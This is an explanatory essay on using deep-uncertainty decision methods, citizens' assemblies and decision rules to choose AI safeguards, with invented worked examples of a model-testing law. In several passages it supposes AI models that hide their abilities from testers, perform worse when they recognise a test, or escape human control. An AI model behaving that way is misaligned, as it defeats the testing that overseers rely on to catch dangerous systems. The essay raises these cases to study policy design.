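# Choosing AI policies with citizens under deep uncertainty: comparing safeguards across many futures without agreed probabilities

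## The dispute over AI catastrophe estimates and the proposal to work around it

Decision making under deep uncertainty is a family of methods for choosing a policy when the people concerned cannot agree on how likely the possible outcomes are. Analysts have used these methods on long-term public problems such as transport planning and climate change. They start with a proposed policy rather than a forecast, test it against many possible futures, find out where it fails, and then try to fix it.

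Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer candidate for this approach. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and policy debates often stall as a result. Some people now propose leaving that probability unsettled and asking ordinary citizens which safeguards would do acceptably well whatever it turns out to be. A safeguard is a policy meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from AI, such as external testing of new models, compulsory incident reporting, or a pause in development triggered by conditions set in advance.

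### How far apart the estimates are

A catastrophe estimate, which people in the industry call "p(doom)", is a stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. These numbers circulated among specialists for years and reached a mass audience in September 2026, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) recounts. Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

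Other prominent people's estimates vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the probability of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, says 10% to 20%, but also that anybody who offers such a probability "is really just making a wild guess".

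Surveys and panels are a better guide than famous individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a figure from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results of a large 2023 survey of AI researchers.

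| Who answered | The event | By when | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction through AI | 2100 | About 3% | *The Economics of p(doom)* |
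| Panel of AI experts, mid-2026 | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Delphi experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm, from AI with dangerous capabilities | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% | Saeri and colleagues |
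| Panel of AI experts, mid-2026 | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |

Much of the spread in this table comes from the definitions. A tenth of humanity is some 800 million people, whereas a single severe hurricane can do $100 billion in damage. An expert could consistently give 21.5% to the Delphi event and 1%, the panel's median if progress is rapid, to the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) criticizes the individual figures on the same grounds, because many experts name no time frame and "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something vaguer. Even a stated time frame can be misreported. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later reports it as a chance of destruction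 "by 2030".

Experts would still disagree even if the definitions were clearer. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed experts' forecasts on many questions about AI. Roughly half of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. The medians in the table show none of this disagreement.

### Why evidence has not closed the gap

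In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another. After debating, they still disagreed widely about the probability of extinction through AI by 2100. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports these figures and quotes the organisers' conclusion that few participants changed their minds.

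The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller exercise in April and May 2023 with 11 people sceptical of AI catastrophe and 11 concerned about it. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes their search for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. The two groups had largely different cruxes. News about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, would have moved concerned participants most, while sceptics were looking for evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI capabilities, where evidence arrives fastest, was not a strong crux for either group, so AI can advance a great deal without bringing their estimates closer together.

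Track records don't settle the dispute either. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Experts had given a probability of 21.4%, and superforecasters 9.3%, to the score that language models reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This counts against the superforecasters, who gave the lower catastrophe estimates, but only modestly, since someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about whether it kills everyone.

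Experts may also disagree because many of them are unfamiliar with AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little of the core concepts of AI safety. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Field's respondents fell into two camps, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that people cannot control. Teaching the safety concepts might narrow that gap a little, but it would not obviously help with people who know the concepts well and still disagree.

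### Are the numbers fit for policy at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think governments should stop using estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. They start from the political premise that a state owes people reasons when it restricts what they may do, and that a probability doesn't count as a reason unless the forecaster can justify it to a sceptic. They then consider how a forecaster might do this.

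Insurers justify their figures by induction from the past accidents of similar drivers. Extinction through AI has no such reference class. People have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as stand-ins, but we can't infer from either whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or keep control of one. Astronomers can partly deduce the risk from asteroids, because they can use physics to relate an asteroid's size to the frequency of impacts, with data from thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of technology and government. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, which they can support only with a good record on other questions.

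Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about how many forecasts are needed to tell from two forecasters' scores which is better. Both forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one always reports it and the other never reports less than a floor, ε, of 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only a fraction ε of events fall below the floor. On those events the two forecasters' logarithmic scores, a standard measure of accuracy, differ on average by roughly ε, so the average difference over all events is roughly ε². Chance variation in an average over N events shrinks only as 1/√N, so it drops below ε² when N is of the order of 1/ε⁴, which for a floor of 1% means a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the figure is a trillion.

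The mathematics is sound, but it applies to only part of the dispute. It concerns people who say 1% when the truth is one in a million. By the same formula, a floor of 20% would be detectable after hundreds of forecasts. Scoring can't settle the disagreement between those who say 1% and those who say 20% because the reference class is missing, and there are not hundreds of comparable events to score.

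It matters whether the probability of extinction is a guess, because people multiply it by the number of lives at stake. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. When so many lives depend on it, even a tiny probability can justify a very large effort. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no method supports the probability. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and to adopt policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk" that help on balance even if the risk is negligible.

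That advice is close to the methods for deep uncertainty, but it tests policies only at the low end of the risk range. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander asked how anyone can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary if the forecasts are so unreliable. Policies ought to help if the risk is high, too. The objection seems right. A conditional pause may well fail a test that assumes negligible risk, while a purely voluntary reporting scheme may fail one that assumes high risk.

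Hickman (2024), who works at Metaculus, defends the estimates in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. The paper replies that probabilities for rare and unique events are useful for policy because they let the public track who predicts AI progress well, and because they complement scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept some of this, since they favour forecasts of nearer milestones.

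A deeper reply is that nobody can avoid giving a probability, because their choices imply one. Suppose a safeguard costs C, a catastrophe would cost L, and the safeguard would remove a share r of the risk. Someone who weighs expected costs against expected benefits adopts the safeguard when the probability of catastrophe exceeds C/(rL). If the catastrophe would cost ten thousand times as much as the safeguard, and the safeguard removes a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 0.1%. Ministers who reject the safeguard are acting as if the probability were lower than that, even if they say they don't make forecasts. This argument gives only a bound on the probability, and only for someone who accepts the values of C, L and r and agrees that expected costs should decide the matter. Decision theorists dispute that last condition. Still, anyone who claims to choose without probabilities has to explain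 why their choice doesn't imply one.

### Deep uncertainty and agreement on decisions

Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, says deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision "do not know or do not agree on" how likely the alternative futures are or how actions lead to consequences. Many writers add disagreement about how to value the outcomes. An insurer covering car accidents faces ordinary risk. The company and its customers can work from much the same odds and need only settle who pays how much to transfer that risk. Because disagreement is enough to create deep uncertainty, a government that has to listen to both Yampolskiy and LeCun faces it even if each of them is quite confident.

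AI catastrophe fits every part of the definition of deep uncertainty. People disagree about how likely it is and about what actions would reduce the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think that restricting AI development would probably increase it. People also disagree about how much worse extinction is than a disaster that leaves survivors. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) has already called for AI safety policy to draw on the methods for deep uncertainty, though mainly out of concern about organisations that use language models for strategic advice.

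Robert Lempert of the policy research organisation RAND calls the usual order of analysis "predict then act". Analysts first settle what the future will be like, then work out the best decision for it, then check how sensitive that decision is to their assumptions. Everyone has to agree on the assumptions before anyone can act. When the uncertainty is deep, Lempert argues, analysts tend to understate it, rival analyses produce gridlock, and a precise-looking forecast leaves decision makers open to surprise.

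The alternative is to "agree on decisions", a phrase Lempert connects with *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a 2014 World Bank paper by Kalra and colleagues. The parties start instead with a proposed policy, use models and data to find the conditions under which it would fail, and revise it to make it more robust, meaning that it does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. Robust decision making, the best-known procedure of this kind, may run a model thousands or millions of times. The parties never have to agree on which future is coming. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% might both want companies to report serious incidents, for different reasons.

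Something like this has already happened without any modelling. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The statement refers to "a real risk" but gives no probability. However, the signatories agreed on getting the option to slow down, which is the easier part. I expect the old disagreement to return over whether and when to use that option.

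Lempert hopes for more than agreement on particular policies. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) claims that the methods "can repair the fractured conversations among policy experts, decisionmakers, and the public". He reasons that predictions undermine trust when everyone is sure to be surprised, and that people do better to work out robust solutions together, using several models and learning as they go. Lempert also said in an earlier talk that disagreements over values often become disagreements over facts. If so, a quarrel about p(doom) may partly be a quarrel about companies, regulation and progress, and discussing policies directly would at least bring it into the open. This hope, from one of the methods' leading developers, is plausible, but testing it requires observing whether conversations recover when people use the methods.

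### Bringing in citizens

Even agreement among experts would not be enough. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, argue that groups and cultures will inevitably disagree about which trade-offs to accept, so societies need ways of making decisions about AI that everyone will see as legitimate.

A citizens' assembly is one such way. Organisers invite randomly selected households or residents, and from those who accept they draw a group, often of 50 to 150 people, that matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. Over several days or weekends, the members hear and question experts and campaigners with opposing views, talk in small groups with a trained facilitator, and vote on recommendations. Governments are usually free to ignore the result. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended ending the country's near-total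 ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

The lottery matters a great deal for a subject like AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at an AI risk event at Harvard University gave a median answer between 40% and 60% before the event, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. People who choose to attend such an event don't represent the general public. A lottery reduces this self-selection but doesn't eliminate it, because people can refuse the invitation.

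Citizens could of course give catastrophe estimates of their own, but that would only add another row to the table. The proposal asks them to judge policies. It amounts to three claims, each of which could turn out to be false:

1. People can judge safeguards without agreed probabilities. This fails if participants cannot follow the comparison, or if they quietly pick the future they find most likely and choose for that one.
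2. Some safeguards pass in most futures. This fails if the only policies that pass are too weak to matter, or if they pass because somebody left the difficult futures out.
3. The result settles something that the estimates could not. This fails if people with high and low estimates go on to disagree just as much about which futures to include, how to score the outcomes and where to set the pass mark.

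## How the methods work, step by step

The methods for deep uncertainty differ mainly in how they test a policy. Exploratory modelling runs a computer model under many sets of assumptions. Robust decision making (RDM) is a procedure for decision makers based on such runs. Assumption-based planning needs only a written plan and a group of people willing to look for its weaknesses.

### Exploratory modelling

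*Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) points out that policy analysts can rarely check a simulation against reality, the way engineers can check a simulated wing by putting a real one in a wind tunnel. For example, nobody can fight World War III several times to check a combat simulation. Bankes, a researcher at RAND, tells a cautionary tale in which military chiefs commission a simulation meant to be detailed enough to settle every question about what weapons to buy. The program grows to several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs. Small changes to an input sometimes reverse the result, and nobody can test more than a few of them. Eventually the chiefs abandon the program and start work on its successor. In Bankes's view, they were wrong to assume that extra detail makes an untestable model more accurate.

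Bankes proposed treating each run of a model as an experiment that shows what follows if certain assumptions hold, not as a forecast. Bankes's article the following year, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), defines exploratory modelling as "using computational experiments to assist in reasoning" about systems with significant uncertainty. Analysts run many cases, often on several rival models, and look for conclusions that hold in all of them. The main result is how sensitive the outcomes are to the inputs, which modellers usually check as an afterthought, if at all.

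Model runs can support a conclusion even if nobody believes any one of them. One way is to choose assumptions unfavourable to a policy and check whether it still performs acceptably. Suppose that a law on testing AI models keeps harm acceptably low even when the tests miss half of the dangerous models. Two experts who put the share missed at 10% and 40% can then stop arguing about the figure, because the law keeps harm acceptably low either way. Analysts can also collect the worst cases for each policy, or look for cases in which spending more money makes a difference. They still have to justify their conclusions with a sound argument. Bankes compares the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work something out but which nobody would cite as a reason to believe the answer.

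The number of possible models and cases is infinite, so analysts have to choose which ones to run. RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) calls this choice "the central problem" of the method. Since nobody can validate the models, critics have to examine the research strategy instead: which models the analysts included, how they sampled from them, and how they reasoned from the runs to the conclusion. For example, if analysts leave out every model in which an AI system deceives its testers, testing laws will appear very robust.

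Exploratory modelling needs a computer model, and in Bankes's account the analysts do nearly all the work. The people who must decide come in mainly at the end, when they judge the argument, whereas robust decision making (RDM) brings them in at the start.

### Framing the decision

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RDM as a cycle. Participants and analysts frame the decision, run each policy in many futures, find where it fails, display the trade-offs, revise the policy and repeat the steps.

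The following example of the cycle is invented, including all its numbers. A government is considering a law under which independent testers check every new AI model for the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks, and a regulator blocks the release of any model in which they find it.

Participants first sort everything that matters into four categories, which RDM analysts call XLRM. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) sets out the categories. For the testing law, they contain the following.

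| Category | What belongs in it | Entries for the testing law |
|---|---|---|
| X: external uncertainties | Factors outside the planners' control | How many dangerous models developers submit each year; what share of these the tests miss; how many dangerous models reach the public from outside the law's reach, through theft or release abroad |
| L: policy levers | Actions the planners can take | The testing law; compulsory incident reporting; a conditional pause |
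| R: relationships | How the levers and uncertainties produce outcomes | Dangerous models in public hands = those the tests miss + those from outside the law's reach |
| M: measures of success | Outcomes people care about, with pass marks | At most four dangerous models reaching the public each year; cost; delay to useful products |

The sorting is difficult because, as Popper notes, one group's external uncertainty may be what another group controls. A national regulator has to treat releases abroad as an X, whereas governments negotiating a treaty could list them under L. A citizens' assembly therefore needs to know whose decision it is advising on before it can fill in the table.

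People often disagree about the relationships (R) too. Popper gives the example of two former US ambassadors to the United Nations, one from each party, who could read the same evidence and recommend different policies because they hold different beliefs about cause and effect. Similarly, people who see AI as an agent beyond human control will want an R in which some models hide their abilities from testers, which people who see AI as a tool may find absurd. Analysts using RDM don't have to choose between these versions because they can run both.

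Participants set the pass mark, along with the other goals and options. In the example, officials choose four because they think network defenders can cope with four new dangerous models a year. Analysts supply evidence about the uncertainties and turn the relationships into code.

### Running the policy and finding where it fails

The relationship in the table amounts to a one-line model. If developers submit *n* dangerous models in a year, the tests miss a share *m* of them, and another *u* reach the public from outside the law's reach, then the public gets

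*D* = *n* × *m* + *u*

dangerous models that year. The law passes if *D* is no more than 4. Let *n* be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, let *m* be 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%, and let *u* be 0, 1, 2 or 3. These values give 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 futures. In one of them, developers submit eight dangerous models, the tests miss 40%, and two more come from abroad. The public then gets 3.2 + 2 = 5.2 dangerous models, on average, and the law fails.

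Without the law, *D* is *n* + *u*, and it exceeds 4 in 80 of the 100 futures. With the law, it exceeds 4 in 28. Real studies have too many factors to try every combination, so analysts sample. Popper says they frequently use a Latin hypercube, a sampling scheme that spreads the runs evenly over the range of each factor.

The number of failures depends on which futures the analysts include, so 28 failures in 100 futures doesn't mean a 28% chance of failure. If the analysts decide that three dangerous models from outside the law's reach is too far-fetched, and drop those 25 futures, the same law fails in 13 of the remaining 75, or 17%.

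The next step is to find what the 28 failures have in common. Scenario discovery searches for a simple rule that picks out the failures and little else. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) gives three measures of how good a rule is. Coverage is the share of all the failures that fit the rule. Density is the share of the futures fitting the rule that are failures. Interpretability falls as the rule gets more conditions. Three rules for the testing law show how improving one measure can worsen another.

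| Rule | Futures that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two dangerous models come from outside the law's reach | 50 | 23 | 23/28 = 82% | 23/50 = 46% |
| The same, and the tests miss at least 30% | 30 | 20 | 20/28 = 71% | 20/30 = 67% |
| The same, and developers submit at least six dangerous models | 18 | 17 | 17/28 = 61% | 17/18 = 94% |

With one condition, the rule covers most of the failures, but more than half of the futures that fit it are harmless. With three, it is almost always right but misses 11 failures. Bryant says that no general formula can settle this trade-off. The choice should depend on what the rule is for. Someone looking for early warnings may prefer high coverage because a false alarm does little harm, while a minister who will halt an industry when the conditions arise needs high density.

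The rules in the table are easy to find by hand. For larger problems, analysts usually use the Patient Rule Induction Method, an algorithm that starts with a box containing all the runs and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, choosing slices whose removal raises the density. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for a modelling package, applies it to 882 runs with 89 cases of interest. The box it finds holds 45 runs, all of them of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage 51%. However, the box has six conditions, which are a lot to explain to a minister or a citizens' assembly.

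Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, criticizes the algorithm for seeking only high density, which leaves analysts to consider coverage and interpretability afterwards. Kwakkel proposes optimizing all three from the start. That should produce a better set of rules, though people would still have to choose one.

Anyone with the same runs, pass mark and settings can reproduce a scenario found in this way, so it is harder to accuse the analysts of choosing a frightening or comforting story than if they had made the scenario up. But someone must decide what counts as failure before the search begins. If the pass mark for the testing law were three dangerous models a year instead of four, the law would fail in 52 futures instead of 28, and the best rules would change too.

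i2Insights' *Dealing with deep uncertainty* (2017) assigns that decision to stakeholders, who discuss which outcomes are desirable and rule out scenarios that nobody can give a logical argument for. It lists as an open question what to do when a scenario that one person wants to avoid is one that another person would welcome. For instance, an AI company might count a year's delay to a useful product as a failure of the testing law, while a safety campaigner might count it as a success. Analysts can run scenario discovery separately for each definition of failure and show both sides the results. They can't merge the two definitions without taking a side.

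### Trade-offs and revision

Once the participants know where a policy fails, they look for ways to fix it. Suppose they add compulsory incident reporting to the testing law, and the reports let the regulator find and withdraw half of the missed models before anyone does serious damage with them. *D* becomes *n* × *m*/2 + *u*, and the failures drop from 28 to 9. In all nine, at least two dangerous models come from outside the law's reach, so the participants might next consider agreements with other governments.

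Reporting also costs money, so at this step the analysts show the trade-offs. They often use regret, the gap between how a policy does in a given future and how the best available policy would have done there. Popper plots the average regret of four plans against the odds of a stressful scenario in an illustrative chart. One plan does well when the scenario is unlikely, another does well when it is likely, and a third is usually second best whatever the odds. An analyst looking for the best plan in two or three scenarios would probably reject the third plan, but it may appeal to people who can't agree on the odds.

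The testing law allows a similar comparison. Take the scenario defined by all three conditions in the table. Reporting cuts the failures from 17 to 9 among the 18 futures that fit the scenario, and from 11 to none among the other 82. Say that a failure costs society 100 units and reporting costs 20. If all the futures inside the scenario count equally, and so do all those outside it, reporting saves an average of 44.4 units inside and 13.4 outside. It is worth having when

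44.4*p* + 13.4(1 − *p*) > 20,

where *p* is the probability of the scenario. That works out at a *p* above about 21%.

The analysis now uses a probability again, but people no longer have to agree on its value. Someone who says 30% and someone who says 90% will both want reporting, while people who say 5% and 15% will both reject it. Someone at 10% and someone at 50% will still disagree, but if reporting cost only 10 units, it would be worth having at any probability and they would not need to settle the dispute. This is the best case for RDM, and it depends on finding a safeguard whose cost is low enough and on people accepting the weights inside each group of futures, which are themselves a judgement about probabilities. Some methods rank policies without using *p* at all, and decision theorists disagree about which of them make sense.

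Real studies can reduce much larger problems to a few key factors. Lempert and colleagues varied 17 factors in an analysis of US terrorism insurance. Two of them most affected whether the government's scheme saved taxpayers money: how likely a very large attack was, and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. The analysts drew a chart with these two factors as its axes, so readers could find their own assumptions on it and see which policy those assumptions favoured.

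The participants decide when to stop revising. Before they stop, analysts can use the computer to search for futures in which the emerging conclusion fails, which gives doubters a fair chance to be proved right. The full procedure requires a computer model, but people make most of the important decisions outside the model, when they choose the policies, the range of futures and the pass marks.

### Assumption-based planning

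James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners start with a written plan and identify what would have to be true for it to work. The testing law suits this method because it relies on tests detecting dangerous abilities before release.

The group first lists the plan's assumptions. Some are explicit, such as that the tests work. Others are easy to overlook because nobody wrote them down. For example, a law that requires the test just before release works only if a model does no harm until then.

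Next, the group identifies the load-bearing assumptions, which are those whose failure would make the plan fail. The group may have assumed that testers will finish their reports within 30 days, but the law could still work if they took longer, whereas it would fail if the tests regularly missed what they were meant to find. The group then asks which load-bearing assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that they could plausibly prove false during the plan's lifetime. In a stable country, the assumption that courts will enforce the law is load-bearing but probably not vulnerable.

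For each assumption that is both, the group identifies an observable sign that the assumption is failing (a signpost), an action that makes it more likely to hold (a shaping action), and an action that prepares for its failure (a hedging action). The results for the testing law might look like this.

| Assumption | How it could break | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
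| Tests reveal what a model can do | A model does worse when it recognises a test, or users unlock new abilities with better tools | Later tests find abilities that the first ones missed | Give testers more time and fuller access to the model | Require incident reports and let the regulator withdraw models |
| A model does no harm before release | Thieves copy it, or the developer's own use of it causes an accident | Attempted thefts, or accidents inside companies | Set security standards for developers | Inspect unreleased models |
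| Dangerous models come from developers who obey the law | Developers in other countries release similar models | Untested models abroad catch up with those at home | Agree common testing standards with other governments | Strengthen the defences of hospitals and power grids |

None of this requires a computer model. The participants can do almost everything, with an analyst to run the discussion and experts to explain how an assumption might fail. Popper suggests using the method at the outset to compare several rival plans. When everyone has to list the weak points of every plan, including their own, they may spend less time arguing for the one they prefer.

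Popper pairs it with an exercise in which the group describes a future it wants, then describes the present, and then compares ways to get from the present to that future. People with different fears about AI may find it easier to begin with a future they would all like than with a forecast.

The group doesn't have to state any probabilities, but it roughly judges probability every time it decides whether an assumption is vulnerable. For example, someone who finds it absurd that a model could recognise a test will want to strike out that row of the table. The group might sensibly keep any assumption that a substantial minority thinks could fail, since a signpost usually takes little effort.

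A more serious weakness is that the method considers assumptions one at a time. In the numerical example, the law passes even when the tests miss half of the dangerous models, if developers submit only two a year. It also passes when three dangerous models come from outside the law's reach, if the tests miss no more than one from inside it. The problems arise when such conditions combine. Lempert and colleagues report the same pattern in a study of a Californian water agency's plan, where the high costs came from three conditions that did damage only in combination. A group checking assumptions one by one could easily judge each tolerable and never consider them together.

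### Adaptive plans, signposts and triggers

Signposts are of little use unless someone acts on them, so an adaptive plan sets out in advance what to do now, what to watch, and what to do if the signs change. A trigger is the value at which the planned response begins. Popper says that such a plan can take the form of "if–then" statements, and contrasts it with the usual practice of improvising a Plan B when Plan A goes wrong. A conditional pause on AI development is an adaptive plan if it specifies the conditions and who will check them.

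Lempert and colleagues show in a model how much difference this can make. The water agency's original 25-year plan cost at least 20% more than expected in nearly 120 of 200 cases. The analysts then kept the plan's early steps but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap exceeded a preset threshold. The number of high-cost cases fell to about 30. Adding more recycling and water storage at the start reduced it to 25.

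Scenario discovery can help set the triggers. The testing law nearly always fails when tests miss at least 30% of dangerous models, developers submit at least six of them, and at least two more come from outside the law's reach. A regulator could track all three numbers and tighten the rules before they reach those values, because new rules take time to come into force.

Measuring a signpost can be difficult, though. Suppose that developers submit six dangerous models a year, that each miss is independent of the others, and that thorough tests after release eventually expose every model the first tests missed. The trigger is two or more misses in a year. If the true miss rate is a tolerable 10%, the trigger gives a false alarm in about 11% of years. If the true rate is 30%, it goes off in only 58% of years. A trigger of one miss would raise that to 88%, but it would also give a false alarm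 in 47% of years when the true rate is 10%. No threshold works well with so few models to count, so the regulator would do better to watch several signs at once.

Water shortages also build up slowly enough for a check every five years. AI harms may develop too quickly for that. If a catastrophe is the sign that tests are failing, a plan to respond afterwards is useless, and even a useful warning may arrive too late for a legislature to act on it. For the worst harms, the plan needs signposts that appear well before the harm, such as a near miss or a test result that later proves wrong. Where nobody can think of such a signpost, the precaution has to be in place from the beginning.

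Adaptive plans could help with the dispute over catastrophe estimates. People who think AI is harmless can accept a conditional pause because they expect the trigger never to go off, while those who think it is dangerous can accept the same pause because they expect it to be triggered. Both sides have to believe the government would act on the trigger, and they will probably argue about how sensitive to make it, but they would be arguing about something they can observe.

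Participants say which changes would worry them and which responses they would accept. Analysts look for measurable signs of those changes and test possible triggers for the responses, ideally with a model. A group can write an adaptive plan without a model, but it would then have to guess how often its triggers would fail.

### Working without a formal model

There is no trusted computer model of how AI safeguards affect the risk of catastrophe, and building even a rough one takes time and money. Popper thinks much of RDM can work without a computer model. On this view, a model is any explicit and systematic account of how actions lead to outcomes in given circumstances. Diplomats have sophisticated models of this kind in their heads.

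Analysts put these models on paper by asking experts or planners for causal statements about the problem, such as "if developers know the tests in advance, they will train their models to pass them". They compile the statements into one structure, which can be a decision tree or a set of rules, and mark where people disagree about whether an effect exists or how strong it is. They then vary each disputed effect as they would an uncertain number in a computer model. People can rank effects as stronger or weaker without putting probabilities on them.

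A group could do the rest by hand if the problem is small. Three uncertain factors, each either high or low, give eight futures. The participants could discuss whether the testing law passes in each one, then look for a rule that covers the failures and calculate its coverage and density. Ten factors would give 1,024 futures, which is too many to work through this way.

Popper considers the objection that such models are ad hoc and so may be spurious, and replies that people already use them whenever they argue about policy, so it is better to make them public for others to compare and test. That is a good reason to write the models down, but it doesn't make them accurate. If the experts all overlook something, even a neat diagram will leave it out.

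Working without a computer also makes unexpected results harder to discover. Bankes called the computer a "prosthesis for the imagination" because even simple models can surprise the people who build them. In the testing example, few people would guess that lowering the pass mark from four to three nearly doubles the number of failures. A group that judges each future by discussion relies on the intuitions its members already had, so it may well find out where they disagree, but is much less likely to notice a mistake they all share.

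## What decision theory says about choosing without probabilities

People who have agreed on a list of futures, and on how each policy does in them, still have to choose a policy. If they had probabilities, they could follow the standard advice and choose the policy with the highest expected value, which is found by multiplying the policy's score in each future by that future's probability and adding the results. Without probabilities, they can use one of several rules, which lead to different choices even in very small problems. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared such rules by their axioms, treating the decision as a game in which nature is the other player.

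### An invented choice among three policies

This example and its scores are invented. A government considers four futures. In A, AI progresses slowly. In B, it progresses fast and safely. In C, criminals or hostile states use it to do serious harm, and in D, people lose control of it. The government can choose light rules, compulsory testing with emergency powers to withdraw a model, or a conditional pause with triggers so sensitive that it also halts a lot of harmless work. The participants score each policy from 0 to 100 in each future, based on everything they care about.

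| Policy | A: slow progress | B: fast and safe | C: serious misuse | D: loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 90 | 95 | 30 | 0 |
| Testing plus emergency powers | 80 | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| Conditional pause | 50 | 40 | 75 | 70 |

If one policy did at least as well as another in every future, the participants could discard the other without further argument. No policy here does, so they have to weigh some futures against others to choose.

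A cautious group might choose the policy whose worst score is highest. The worst scores are 0, 20 and 40, so this group would choose the pause.

A second group might try to keep its largest regret as small as possible, where regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same future. The best scores in the four futures are 90, 95, 75 and 70. Testing falls short of them by 10, 15, 5 and 50, so its largest regret is 50. The largest regret is 55 for the pause, in future B, and 70 for light rules, in future D. This group would therefore choose testing.

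A third group might set a pass mark. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend this approach, which they call robust satisficing, when uncertainty is severe. People decide what outcome is good enough, then look for the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. With a pass mark of 60, testing passes in three of the four futures and the other two policies pass in two each. If the pass mark is 40, the pause passes in all four.

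| Rule | Light rules | Testing | Pause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst score | 0 | 20 | 40 | Pause |
| Smallest maximum regret | 70 | 50 | 55 | Testing |
| Most futures at 60 or above | 2 | 3 | 2 | Testing |
| Most futures at 40 or above | 2 | 3 | 4 | Pause |
| Highest average, all futures weighted equally | 53.8 | 62.5 | 58.8 | Testing |

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed another rule in 1951, which scores each policy by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. In this example, people who give the best case less than two-thirds of the weight choose the pause, and people who give it more choose light rules. Nobody using this rule chooses testing, because testing's advantage is that it does fairly well in three futures, and the rule counts only each policy's best and worst cases.

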